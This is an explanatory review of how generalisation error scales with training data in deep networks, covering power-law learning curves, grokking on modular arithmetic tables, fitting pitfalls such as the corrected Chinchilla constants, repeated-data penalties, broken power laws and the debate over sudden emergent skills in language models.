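# Scaling laws for generalisation in deep networks, and whether they show abrupt transitions like grokking

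## Learning curves, grokking and invariance

A deep network is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in successive layers. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's answers on a collection of examples with the correct answers, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeating this for thousands or millions of steps. Generalisation is success on examples outside that collection. A scaling law for generalisation is a formula for how fast the error rate on new examples falls as the collection, the network or the amount of computation grows. On most tasks that researchers have measured, the formula is smooth. But some small artificial tasks show what researchers call grokking, in which a network goes from failing on nearly all new examples to solving nearly all of them, long after it has fitted the examples it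 trained on.

### The learning curve

Training-set size, n, is the number of distinct training examples, so going through the same thousand images a hundred times leaves n at one thousand. Generalisation error is the error on new examples from the same source as the training examples. This error can be the share of wrong answers or the loss, a finer measure that depends on how much probability the network gave to the right answer. The two don't always change together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a network whose probability for the correct class rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while its accuracy stays at zero, because some wrong class still scores slightly higher.

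A learning curve plots generalisation error against n. Each point requires at least one complete training run. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) shuffled a large training set, took subsets that roughly doubled in size, trained networks on each, and scored them all on the same held-out examples. A training curve instead shows the error after each number of steps in a single run at a single n.

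Over a wide range of n, learning curves usually follow a power law:

error = a·n^(−α) + c

The constant a sets the overall height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the error falls. The constant c is the irreducible error, the part that remains however many examples the network gets. Mislabelled examples and ambiguous inputs both contribute to it. Hestness and colleagues also found that a network of fixed size stops improving once the data outgrow its capacity, so a value of c fitted to one network's results may reflect that network's capacity more than the task.

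Moving c to the left-hand side and taking logarithms gives

log(error − c) = log a − α·log n

which is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. The subtraction matters. Take a = 1, α = 0.5 and c = 0.1. At n = 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 the errors are 0.2, 0.11 and 0.101, and on logarithmic axes those three points bend towards the horizontal, as if learning had nearly stopped. With 0.1 subtracted they become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, a tenfold fall for every hundredfold increase in data, which is the slope of −0.5 that went in. A wrong guess at c puts a bend into a curve that has none, and Zhao warns that it distorts the estimate of α too.

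The exponent α strongly affects how much data it takes to reduce the error. If c = 0, multiplying n by k multiplies the error by k^(−α), so halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. That is about 7 times as much at α = 0.35 and 1,024 times as much at α = 0.1.

| Exponent α | Error left after doubling n | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
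| 0.5 | 71% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 | 78% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 0.1 | 93% | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.07 | 95% | about 20,000 times | about 190 trillion times |

Classical theory often arrives at an exponent of 0.5 or 1, while Hestness and colleagues measured values between 0.07 and 0.35 on real tasks.

Under a pure power law, each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error, whether n goes from one thousand to two thousand or from one billion to two billion. A sudden drop would appear as a short stretch where the curve falls far more steeply than on either side. Hestness and colleagues sketch three regions in real learning curves: very small training sets, where a network does no better than guessing; the power law; and a final flattening at the irreducible error. Even a well-behaved curve therefore bends where guessing gives way to learning, which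 raises the question of how sharp that bend can be.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, using a word that the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for complete understanding. They worked with tables of simple operations. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, which uses the numbers 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96, as a clock returns to its start. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. So 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. Excluding division by zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. They trained a small transformer, the design behind current language models, with about 400,000 weights, on half of the entries, and it had to fill in the rest. Each symbol was an arbitrary token, so the network had to infer any structure from the way the tokens appeared together.

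Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half showed very little sign of generalisation until 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. The loss on the held-out half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000. Anyone who followed the common practice of stopping the run when that loss began to rise would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

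That conclusion would have been reasonable at step 1,000. A lookup table of the training entries and a rule for dividing modulo 97 give identical answers on the training half, so training accuracy can't show which one the network has learned. Zhao measures the delay by dividing the step at which held-out accuracy passes a chosen threshold by the step at which training accuracy passes it. Here the ratio is around a thousand.

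Power and colleagues set up this run to make the delay obvious. They left out weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training and greatly improved generalisation in their other runs. Long delays were also typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalisation. With more data, the two accuracies rose closer together. Outside such tables, *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and the training set-up slightly non-standard.

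### Three axes

The jump in the division experiment occurs along the axis of training steps. Training-set size and model size (the number of weights) are also important axes, and a claim about the shape of a learning curve means little unless it specifies the axis. The axes are easy to confuse, partly because the terminology is loose. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, complains that machine learning uses "learning curve" for error against sample size, for error against iterations, and for error as a joint function of model size, data and computation.

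Test error can drop abruptly with training time without dropping abruptly with training-set size, n. Suppose a network eventually groks division at every n, but takes longer when n is smaller. If every run continues long enough, the learning curve is flat and close to zero, even though error drops abruptly during each run. If all the runs stop at 100,000 steps, only those with enough examples have grokked, so the learning curve drops abruptly at the n that takes 100,000 steps to grok. Doubling the number of steps moves that drop to a smaller n.

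If a cliff stayed at the same training-set size however long training continued, it would mark a critical size below which a network fits its training set but never generalises. Such a cliff could exist even if no single run showed a sudden improvement, because the error could fall gradually in every run and still settle at very different levels above and below the critical size.

Increasing model size can also cause abrupt improvement. A network with too few weights to represent a rule will fail however many examples it is trained on, and adding weights may fix this abruptly. Such a jump would not show how a sufficiently large network responds to more examples. Reports of skills that appear suddenly in larger language models mostly concern increases in model size, often with the amount of data growing at the same time.

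### Transition or crossover

Steepness on a plot is a poor guide to whether a drop is abrupt, because stretching the horizontal axis makes any drop look gradual. Physics has a better test, based on how the change depends on the size of the system. In a transition, such as water freezing at a definite temperature, the change grows sharper without limit as the system gets larger. In a crossover, such as butter softening over a range of temperatures, it stays gradual at every size. A steep curve at a single size could be either, so one has to enlarge the problem and check whether the range over which the change takes place keeps shrinking.

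Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran this test on addition modulo p, using p as the problem size. They varied p and the fraction of the addition table used for training, with 50 runs from different random starting weights for each combination. Instead of the error, they measured how much the activity in one of the network's late layers concentrates in its five main directions of variation, which tends to rise when an organised representation replaces a diffuse one. This measure rose over a broad range of training fractions for small p, and the range narrowed around roughly 0.4 as p increased. The scatter between runs also peaked near there, and the peak kept growing with p, whereas in a crossover it would have levelled off.

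This is decent evidence for a transition as the amount of data changes, but only in one task. The primes went up to only 397, and the comparison used only one formula for a peak that levels off. All runs stopped at 40,000 steps, so the position of the boundary may depend partly on that limit. Bi and colleagues also leave open whether the measure jumps at the boundary or changes continuously across it.

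### Groups, orbits and invariance

Rotating a picture of a handwritten 3 by 90 degrees changes almost all of its pixels, but it is still a 3. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, which is a set of transformations where applying any two in succession gives a member of the set, every member has another that undoes it, and doing nothing counts as a member. Rotations by any angle form a larger group, written SO(2). The orbit of the picture is the set of all versions of it that the group produces, which is four pictures for the quarter turns and a continuous loop of pictures for SO(2).

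A function is invariant under the group if its output is the same everywhere on an orbit, so f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g and input x. A classifier that answers "3" at every angle is invariant on that orbit. A function is equivariant if its output changes in a matching way, so f(g·x) = g·f(x). A network that traces the pen stroke of the digit should be equivariant, because turning the picture by 90 degrees should turn the traced stroke by 90 degrees too. *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (2022) splits each input into its orbit (which shape it is) and its pose (where on the orbit it sits). An equivariant output keeps track of the pose, which an invariant output discards.

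Designers can build some invariance into a network. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small filter at every position, which makes their layers equivariant to shifts of the picture. They may not be equivariant to rotations, and *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) extends the design to cover rotations and reflections. A network without such a design has to learn the invariance from examples, and it may not learn it at all.

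Rotated digits do not fit the definition of invariance exactly. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so the labels are not invariant under the whole group. Turns by angles other than multiples of 90 degrees do not map a square pixel grid onto itself, so the rotated image is only an approximation, which *LieGG* (2022) identifies as a source of noise in experiments on rotated digits. Trained networks, too, are usually invariant only up to some error. A task's invariance is a property of its correct answers, whereas whether a network has learned that invariance depends on its outputs for inputs it has not seen.

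The division table has its own invariance. Multiplying x and y by the same nonzero number leaves x/y unchanged, so the 9,312 entries fall into 97 orbits of 96 entries, and all the entries in an orbit share one answer. Building this invariance into a learner would reduce the examples it needs from more or less the whole table to 97, one from each orbit.

### The kernel regime and feature learning

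Whether a network can learn orbits like these depends on how training changes it. A kernel is a fixed rule that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that as a deep network's layers become infinitely wide, under the standard scaling of the weights, each network weight barely moves from its random starting value, and training becomes equivalent to kernel regression with a kernel that the architecture determines in advance. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy regime. If the kernel scores an upright 3 and a sideways 3 as dissimilar, training does not change that score, and the network needs training examples of 3s at many angles before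 it classifies them correctly.

In the other regime, called feature learning or rich learning, training changes the internal representation, and with it the effective similarity between inputs. Two pictures that began far apart can end up close together because the task does not distinguish between them. According to Lavie and colleagues, this can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the initial kernel suits the task badly. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks had to decide whether two symbols were the same or different, and those closer to the lazy regime needed more training data. Most practical networks lie between the extremes, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that a single division into lazy and rich is too coarse, since very different kinds of learning count as rich. The distinction is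 still relevant to grokking, which Zhao says can arise when a network first fits its training set in a nearly lazy fashion that generalises poorly and only later, as its features change, finds a representation that works on new inputs.

If knowing an invariance cuts the number of examples needed from thousands to a hundred or so, a network that learns one should improve abruptly, provided that it learns the invariance all at once and that the change is visible in the error on ordinary new examples. Under those two assumptions, a network whose error only ever falls along a power law has presumably never learned an invariance. Do learning curves contain sudden drops, and if not, what does that imply about the invariances a network has learned?

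## Measured learning curves on images, speech and text

Researchers have measured learning curves on photographs, speech and ordinary text whose slopes change, but none that drops suddenly. How strongly this counts against abrupt transitions depends on how they made the curves, because the choice of sizes, the tuning and the curve fitting can each hide a sudden change.

### The 2017 survey

Power laws in learning curves are older than modern deep learning. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cortes and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the test error of multilayer networks in 1994. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu carried out the first broad survey, using about 50 years of GPU time. They covered German-to-English translation with up to 4.5 million sentence pairs, prediction of the next word or character in a billion-word corpus,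 classification of ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes with 1 to 800 pictures per class, and transcription of up to 11,940 hours of speech.

Each of these curves followed a power law over part of its range. The exponents were about 0.13 for translation, 0.07 for word-level language modelling, 0.09 for character-level language modelling, 0.31 for image classification and 0.30 for speech recognition. The exponent also depended on how error was measured. For the same ImageNet networks, the share of images where the first guess was wrong fell with an exponent of 0.31, while the share where the first five guesses were all wrong fell with an exponent of 0.49.

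The design of the network mattered less. On word prediction, two rather different designs had the same exponent, 0.066, to within 1%, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design lowers the curve without making it steeper. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions. At one computing budget, transformers that gained layers during training needed 1.55 times less computation than standard ones to reach the same loss, and the advantage grew with the budget. But the paper's horizontal axis is computation, which combines network size with data, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 2017 finding about n.

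Hestness and colleagues sketched a learning curve with three regions, but real tasks showed only two of them. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the ImageNet networks did little better than guessing. Above that, error fell as a power law in the amount of training data. The third region, where the curve flattens at an irreducible error, appeared only in toy problems.

### Tuning at every size

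The best settings change with training-set size, so each point on a learning curve needs its own search. Hestness and colleagues started with the smallest subset and tried a grid of network sizes to find the one with the lowest held-out error. For each larger subset, they projected the best network size from earlier results and trained several candidates near it. In most cases they also varied the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into one step). They sometimes repeated runs from new random starting weights, and they drew the learning curve through the best result for each subset.

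Skipping this search changes the measured learning curve. In translation, the error of two fixed-size networks fell toward a floor with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, whereas choosing the best network at each n gave an exponent of 0.13 and a power law that held over a longer range. In speech, a network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings and one with 6 million at about 860 hours, while much larger networks kept improving. Poor settings could also produce what Hestness and colleagues call accuracy cliffs, where a network did no better than guessing despite having enough data to be well into the power law. A lone cliff in a measured curve is therefore a reason to check the tuning first.

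Their procedure also had a bias in the other direction. When the word and character curves began to drift above the line, at 10% and 2% of the corpus, they searched harder for good hyperparameters, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Searching harder only where points leave the line tends to make the results fit a line, though the extra search is defensible because the curve should show the best error a network can reach.

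Meir, Sardi and colleagues (2022), in *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence*, measured a learning curve for handwritten digits using small training sets of 9 to 120 examples per digit. They optimised five settings at every size and averaged at least 50 samples for each point. The error was close to 0.65 divided by the square root of the number of examples per digit, which predicts an error of about 0.8% for the full set of 6,000 per digit. The exponent also depended on how long they trained. When simpler versions of the network saw each example only once, the exponent rose from 0.30 with one hidden layer to 0.39 with three. After many passes, it was about 0.4 regardless of the number of layers.

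### Language models and the floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, a token being a word or a piece of one. To limit overfitting, they stopped runs on small amounts of text early. They described the loss of large networks as

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / n)^0.095

so each doubling of the text removes about 6% of the loss. The formula has no irreducible error. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening at the upper end, although they pointed out that the loss must flatten somewhere before zero.

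Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted all the results with one formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For a network of fixed size, E + A/N^α is the floor c, and β is the exponent of the learning curve. They also explained that each amount of text needs its own run because training usually lowers the learning rate gradually towards the planned end. The loss partway through a long run is therefore higher than the loss of a shorter run that finished its schedule at the same point, so midway readings make small amounts of text look less useful than they are.

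To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They used the Huber loss, which penalises tiny differences by their square and larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that outlying runs would not dominate. They then searched from many starting values for the constants with the smallest total penalty, and found a β of 0.285 and an E of 1.69.

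Those values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, refitted the formula, and got a β of 0.366 and an E of 1.82. The original team confirmed that the errors came from averaging the penalties instead of summing them and from stopping the search too soon. The same fault made the published error range so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted data from the figure again and also found the published range more than forty times too narrow.

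Even the corrected exponent, 0.366, is almost four times the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found. Much of that gap probably arises because their fit had no floor, meaning a level of loss that more data cannot remove. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss is the exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that more data could still remove. For a very large network at 5 billion tokens, the refitted formula gives a total loss of 2.41, of which more data could remove 0.59, or about a quarter, so the slope is about 0.09. The close match with 0.095 is partly luck, because the two groups used different texts and tokens, but an exponent of 0.09 without a floor and one of 0.37 above a floor can describe the same stretch of curve. The small exponents for words and characters in the 2017 survey also came from fits without a floor, although language certainly has one, since earlier words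 rarely determine the next.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured smaller amounts of text more systematically, using nine network sizes and eight amounts of text from 50 million to 6 billion tokens, mostly in doublings. The fit to 60 runs that used each token once gave a β of 0.427 and explained 99.8% of the variation in loss. On text filtered for educational value, β was 0.459. With ten times the usual weight decay, it was 0.525, but the floor also rose, from 1.84 to 2.05, and a higher floor can compensate for a steeper slope.

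| Task | Training-set sizes | Exponent | Floor in the fit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | 0.13 | none | Hestness and colleagues |
| Photographs, first guess | 1 to 800 per class | 0.31 | none | Hestness and colleagues |
| Speech | up to 11,940 hours | 0.30 | none | Hestness and colleagues |
| Handwritten digits | 9 to 120 per digit | 0.50 | none | Meir and colleagues |
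| Web text | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 0.095 | none | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Large text corpus | 5 to 500 billion tokens | 0.37 | 1.82 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Web text | 50 million to 6 billion tokens | 0.43 | 1.84 | Lovelace and colleagues |

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports a lower exponent for Wikipedia text, about 0.185. It predicts this value from statistics of the text itself, and the curves it reports agree with the prediction.

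### How a bend can look straight

Assuming the wrong error floor c can hide a steepening learning curve, the kind of change that matters most here. Suppose a network's error is 0.501, 0.398, 0.316 and 0.251 at n = 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. With c = 0, these points lie on a straight line of slope −0.1 on a log-log plot. If the true floor is 0.2, the part of the error that more data can remove is 0.301, 0.198, 0.116 and 0.051, and its slope steepens from −0.18 to −0.23 to −0.36. Subtracting 0.2 when the true floor is zero would make the straight line appear to steepen in the same way.

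The data often don't determine which floor is right. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for different sets of constants that fit the same runs about equally well. In an artificial example, they found two fits within 1% of the best possible score whose estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss, far beyond the measured range, differed by a factor of 75. On four published collections of runs, estimates from fits at least as good as the standard one differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from imperfect searching, but the artificial example shows that ambiguity can remain even when the search is nearly perfect.

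Over a short range of n, a power law with a small exponent is hard to distinguish from a logarithm, because (n/n₀)^(−α) is close to 1 − α·ln(n/n₀). With α = 0.1, a tenfold increase in data leaves 79% of the error under the power law and 77% under the logarithm. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) recounts that a 2017 image study by Sun and colleagues reported that accuracy rises with the logarithm of n, whereas Zhai and colleagues later found a power law. The similarity of the two curves may explain the difference. A fit can also depend on a single point. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), on networks that simulate the sprays of particles from collisions, reports an exponent of 0.74 but notes that the point at 6.4 million training tokens dominates the fit.

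How a fit handles outlying runs also matters. The Huber loss reduces the influence of points far from the curve, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that their fit in effect treated the runs with little computation as outliers. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar computation. These runs had the fewest tokens per weight. Nobody knows why they did so badly, though poor tuning is a plausible explanation. Still, a network with very little data for its size is where one would look for a threshold, and standard fitting gives such runs the least influence.

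### Repeated data

When a network sees each token once, more text also means more training steps, so the language-model curves in the table mix two of the three axes. Repeating the text separates them by adding steps without adding new text, as Muennighoff and colleagues did in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). According to the summary of their results in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), repeated text worked almost as well as fresh text for up to about four passes, further passes brought worthwhile gains until about the sixteenth, and the gains ended at about forty.

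Their formula treats repeated text as a smaller quantity of fresh text. It therefore can't describe a loss that rises, which is what happens when a large network goes through a small text too often. Lovelace and colleagues trained for up to 16 passes and added a penalty to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. In its simplest form the penalty is

P·R·N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of weights, U the number of distinct tokens, and P a fitted constant. With this one extra constant, the formula explained 95% of the variation among the repeated runs, against 58% for the older approach. A more flexible version fitted better still, and in it each extra pass did more damage than the one before. Strong weight decay cut P by about 70%. One weakness is that they kept the learning rate the same throughout, and *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter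 Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that fixed settings of this kind lead to poor recommendations about how to train.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each run on repeated text with a run on the same amount of fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Across networks of 23 million to 361 million weights and up to 16 passes, the extra loss from repetition grew almost in proportion to R·N/U, with no visible jump. In separate runs on a fixed amount of distinct text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a network of 127 million weights to 4 for one of 2 billion.

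These formulas imply a learning curve that is steepest when there is little distinct text and gradually becomes shallower, because for a fixed number of passes the penalty shrinks roughly as 1/U, faster than the data term with its exponent of about 0.4. Using the lowest loss in each run instead of the last removes much of the penalty. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) finds that the lowest loss also varies much less between training settings than the full training curve does.

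These results don't rule out a late improvement like that seen in grokking. In the division experiment, the held-out loss also rose for a long time before it fell, and the network went through its few thousand examples thousands of times. Sixteen passes, or the 64 in some of the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, are far too few to compare with that experiment.

### Flat starts and broken power laws

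The best-documented departure from a single power law occurs at small n in fine-tuning, when a network already trained on a large general corpus is trained further on a specific task. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 language models on translation, summarisation and following instructions. They used 14 training-set sizes, doubling from 200 to 1,638,400 examples, with a search for good settings and three runs at each size. The curves started nearly flat, grew steeper, and then followed a power law.

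A power law plus a constant can't do this. On logarithmic axes its slope is −α multiplied by the share of the error above the floor, and that share only shrinks as n grows, so the curve can only become flatter. Lin and colleagues instead used

loss = B/(d + n^β) + E

where d stands for what the model already learned about the task from its general training. When n^β is much smaller than d, new examples hardly change the loss. When it is much larger, the ordinary power law returns. The typical error of this fit was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older formula, which also had four constants.

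The change that Lin and colleagues call a phase transition is gradual. In their formula, the slope of the loss above E on logarithmic axes is −β·n^β/(d + n^β). For the slope to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of its final value, n^β has to grow 81-fold. If β is 0.5, that takes 6,561 times as many examples, which is nearly the whole range they measured. A larger d moves the bend to the right without narrowing it. The loss above E never falls more steeply than the power law it ends in, so it has no sudden drop. As far as the formula describes the data, the change is a crossover in the sense used earlier.

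Learning curves can also start flat outside fine-tuning. This happens when networks train on only a few pictures per class from ImageNet, and *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes many curves that stay near their initial performance and then gradually begin to follow a power law. Lin and colleagues suggest that researchers rarely notice the flat start in general training because even their smallest training sets, at around 100,000 examples, are too large to show it.

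Caballero and colleagues went further and joined several power laws end to end. With one break, their formula is

error = a + b·n^(−c₀)·(1 + (n/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the floor. After a is subtracted, the curve on log-log axes has slope −c₀ well below the break at n = d and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. The constant f controls how sharp the break is. Between the points where 10% and 90% of the change in slope has occurred, n grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 9 for f = 0.5 and 1.25 for f = 0.05. Each further break adds another factor of the same form with its own constants.

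With enough breaks, this formula fits any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a good fit is weak evidence that the breaks are real. They got better evidence by fitting the formula to smaller scales and testing it on larger ones, where it beat four simpler formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. In the image tasks, however, n was the number of images in a large general training set, while the error was measured on a different task with a few examples per class. Some of the bends may therefore reflect the transfer between tasks.

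As f shrinks to zero, the break sharpens into a corner where the slope changes abruptly, but the error itself does not jump. A sudden drop in error needs a very steep segment between two breaks. To cut the error above the floor tenfold within one doubling of n, that segment would need a slope of −3.3, almost seven times the steepest value in the 2017 survey. The delayed, sharp turns that Caballero and colleagues single out occur in arithmetic, including the modular arithmetic in which Power and colleagues found grokking. I know of no comparable drop in the photographs, speech or text above.

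### Between the measured sizes

Most of these curves have points at sizes a factor of two or more apart. A large and lasting drop between two points would still be visible, because every later point would lie below the line through the earlier ones. But the points are too far apart to show how abrupt the drop was, since any break with f below about 0.16 is over within one doubling. The measurements are therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse of the average error in the ranges they cover, but much weaker evidence against small drops.

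Suppose the average error is 20%, and one skill decides the answer in 1% of the test examples, all of which the network gets wrong. If the network masters the skill all at once, the error falls from 20% to 19%, a relative drop of 5%. An ordinary doubling at an exponent of 0.095 reduces the error by about 6%. If both happened over the same doubling, the error would fall by about 11%, then return to its usual rate of decline, and a fit with an adjustable floor could easily absorb the difference. The effect of a skill that decides only 0.1% of the examples would be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

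Averaging over runs can also blur a jump. If each run jumps at a slightly different n, the average falls gradually. Near the jump, some runs would succeed and others fail, so the scatter between runs would peak, as it did in the modular addition experiments of Bi and colleagues. Lin and colleagues used three runs per size, which is too few to show such a peak reliably.

A test set of text or photographs draws on many skills, so averaging over its examples can hide abrupt transitions. If a network learns each skill suddenly but at a different training set size n, its average error can still fall smoothly. To find out whether this happens in language models, researchers have to score each skill separately.

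## Smooth loss and sudden skills in language models

When researchers score language models on one skill at a time, some skills seem to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues drew attention to this in 2022 with hundreds of test results from several families of models, including GPT-3 and PaLM. They called an ability emergent if it could not be predicted by extending the results of smaller models in a straight line. Hong and Hong (2025) recount in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that accuracy in arithmetic, translation and reasoning stayed low over a wide range of model sizes and then rose in a step or a steep S-curve. Meanwhile, GPT-3's loss on ordinary text followed a smooth power law.

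Those plots showed accuracy against the logarithm of model size, not training-set size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo criticised the use of accuracy in an influential 2023 reply.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the sudden jumps came from how the tests were scored. An exact-match test gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets a ten-token answer entirely right is p¹⁰. A steady improvement in p from 0.8 to 0.98 raises that probability from 0.11 to 0.82.

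| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in every ten | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that all fifty are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

On a test of 100 questions with fifty-token answers, models with per-token accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 would probably both score zero, although the second makes half as many mistakes. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the same abilities with continuous scores, most of the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They accepted that some real discontinuities might remain.

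By the physicists' test, the change this scoring produces is a crossover. For the chance of a perfect ten-token answer to go from 10% to 90%, the error per token has to fall from 20.6% to 1.05%, a factor of about 20. For fifty tokens the factor is 21. If the error per token follows a power law in n with an exponent of 0.35, either rise takes between 5,000 and 6,500 times as much data. Longer answers therefore move the rise to larger n but hardly sharpen it. The rise looks abrupt mainly because the plots contain few models, often differing many times over in size, and because the long stretch of slow progress before it is too close to zero to see.

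Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* that one can invent a smooth score for any task, whether or not it measures progress. For example, adding up each digit's distance from the correct digit gives 22 and 11 the same score as answers to 10 + 11, although 22 misses by 1 and 11 misses by 10. A better check is the loss on the answer, which depends directly on the probability the model gives to the right tokens. If that probability jumps, the loss jumps too, and the objection that the scoring method created the jump no longer applies.

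### Flat loss and hidden progress

Jumps in loss do occur in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with exact solutions, including binary addition and multiplication, searching small graphs, and finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum. They never showed a model the same example twice. For each compute budget, they tried a grid of model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates and kept the run with the lowest loss on 1,000 unseen examples.

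For six of the ten tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then fell steeply. For addition and three other tasks, it went from roughly constant to nearly zero. For multiplication and breadth-first search, which visits the points of a network in order of their distance from a starting point, the loss declined slowly before it fell steeply.

Naidu and colleagues found the jump when model size and data grew together, within single training runs, and when they fixed the model size and increased only the number of examples. In the last case, learning on the tasks involving networks of points also split clearly into a slow phase and a fast one. This is the closest of their results to a learning curve with a sudden drop, and it contrasts with all the measurements on photographs, speech and text. But each example appeared only once, so a larger training set also meant more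 training, and the experiment doesn't show whether more passes over a smaller set would have been enough.

Tuning is another reason for some caution. The grid contained four learning rates, spaced by factors of ten, and Hestness and colleagues had seen poor settings produce accuracy cliffs in ordinary tasks. But it would be odd for poor tuning to produce the same pattern in six tasks and also within the best single runs.

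It is less clear whether these jumps are transitions in the strict sense, which should grow sharper as the problem grows. Naidu and colleagues repeated the addition task with numbers of 8 to 128 bits. With longer numbers, the drop came at larger budgets, but the curve kept its shape. The number-sequence task, however, showed no separate phases at a length of 8 and two distinct phases at greater lengths. This is consistent with a sharpening transition, but four lengths are too few to establish one.

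Binary addition shows why the loss can stay flat while a network makes progress. Each bit of the sum depends on the two input bits in that position and the carry from the position before. For random numbers, a network that uses only two of these three values can do little better than guess, because the third is about equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it flips the answer. The loss drops only when the network combines all three. On tasks made of parts like these, partial progress barely improves even a continuous score.

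Naidu and colleagues looked for such partial knowledge with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. They trained the probes on 10,000 held-out examples and compared them with probes on a network with random weights. For the addition task, information about the carry bits appeared during the flat phase, starting with the early positions in the number. They call features that appear during the flat phase "quiet features" and those that appear during the fast phase "loud features".

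To find out whether a network uses a quiet feature, they removed it. If x is the network's internal activity at one position and the probe computes w·x + b, they replaced x with

x* = x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²)·w

which is the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided between 0 and 1. They compared the damage with the effect of removing a random direction.

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after removal | Loss after removing a random direction |
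|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | carry | below 0.000001 | 0.031 | below 0.000001 |
| 16-bit addition | next input bit | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| 32-bit addition | next input bit | below 0.000001 | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit multiplication | carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search | points waiting for a visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

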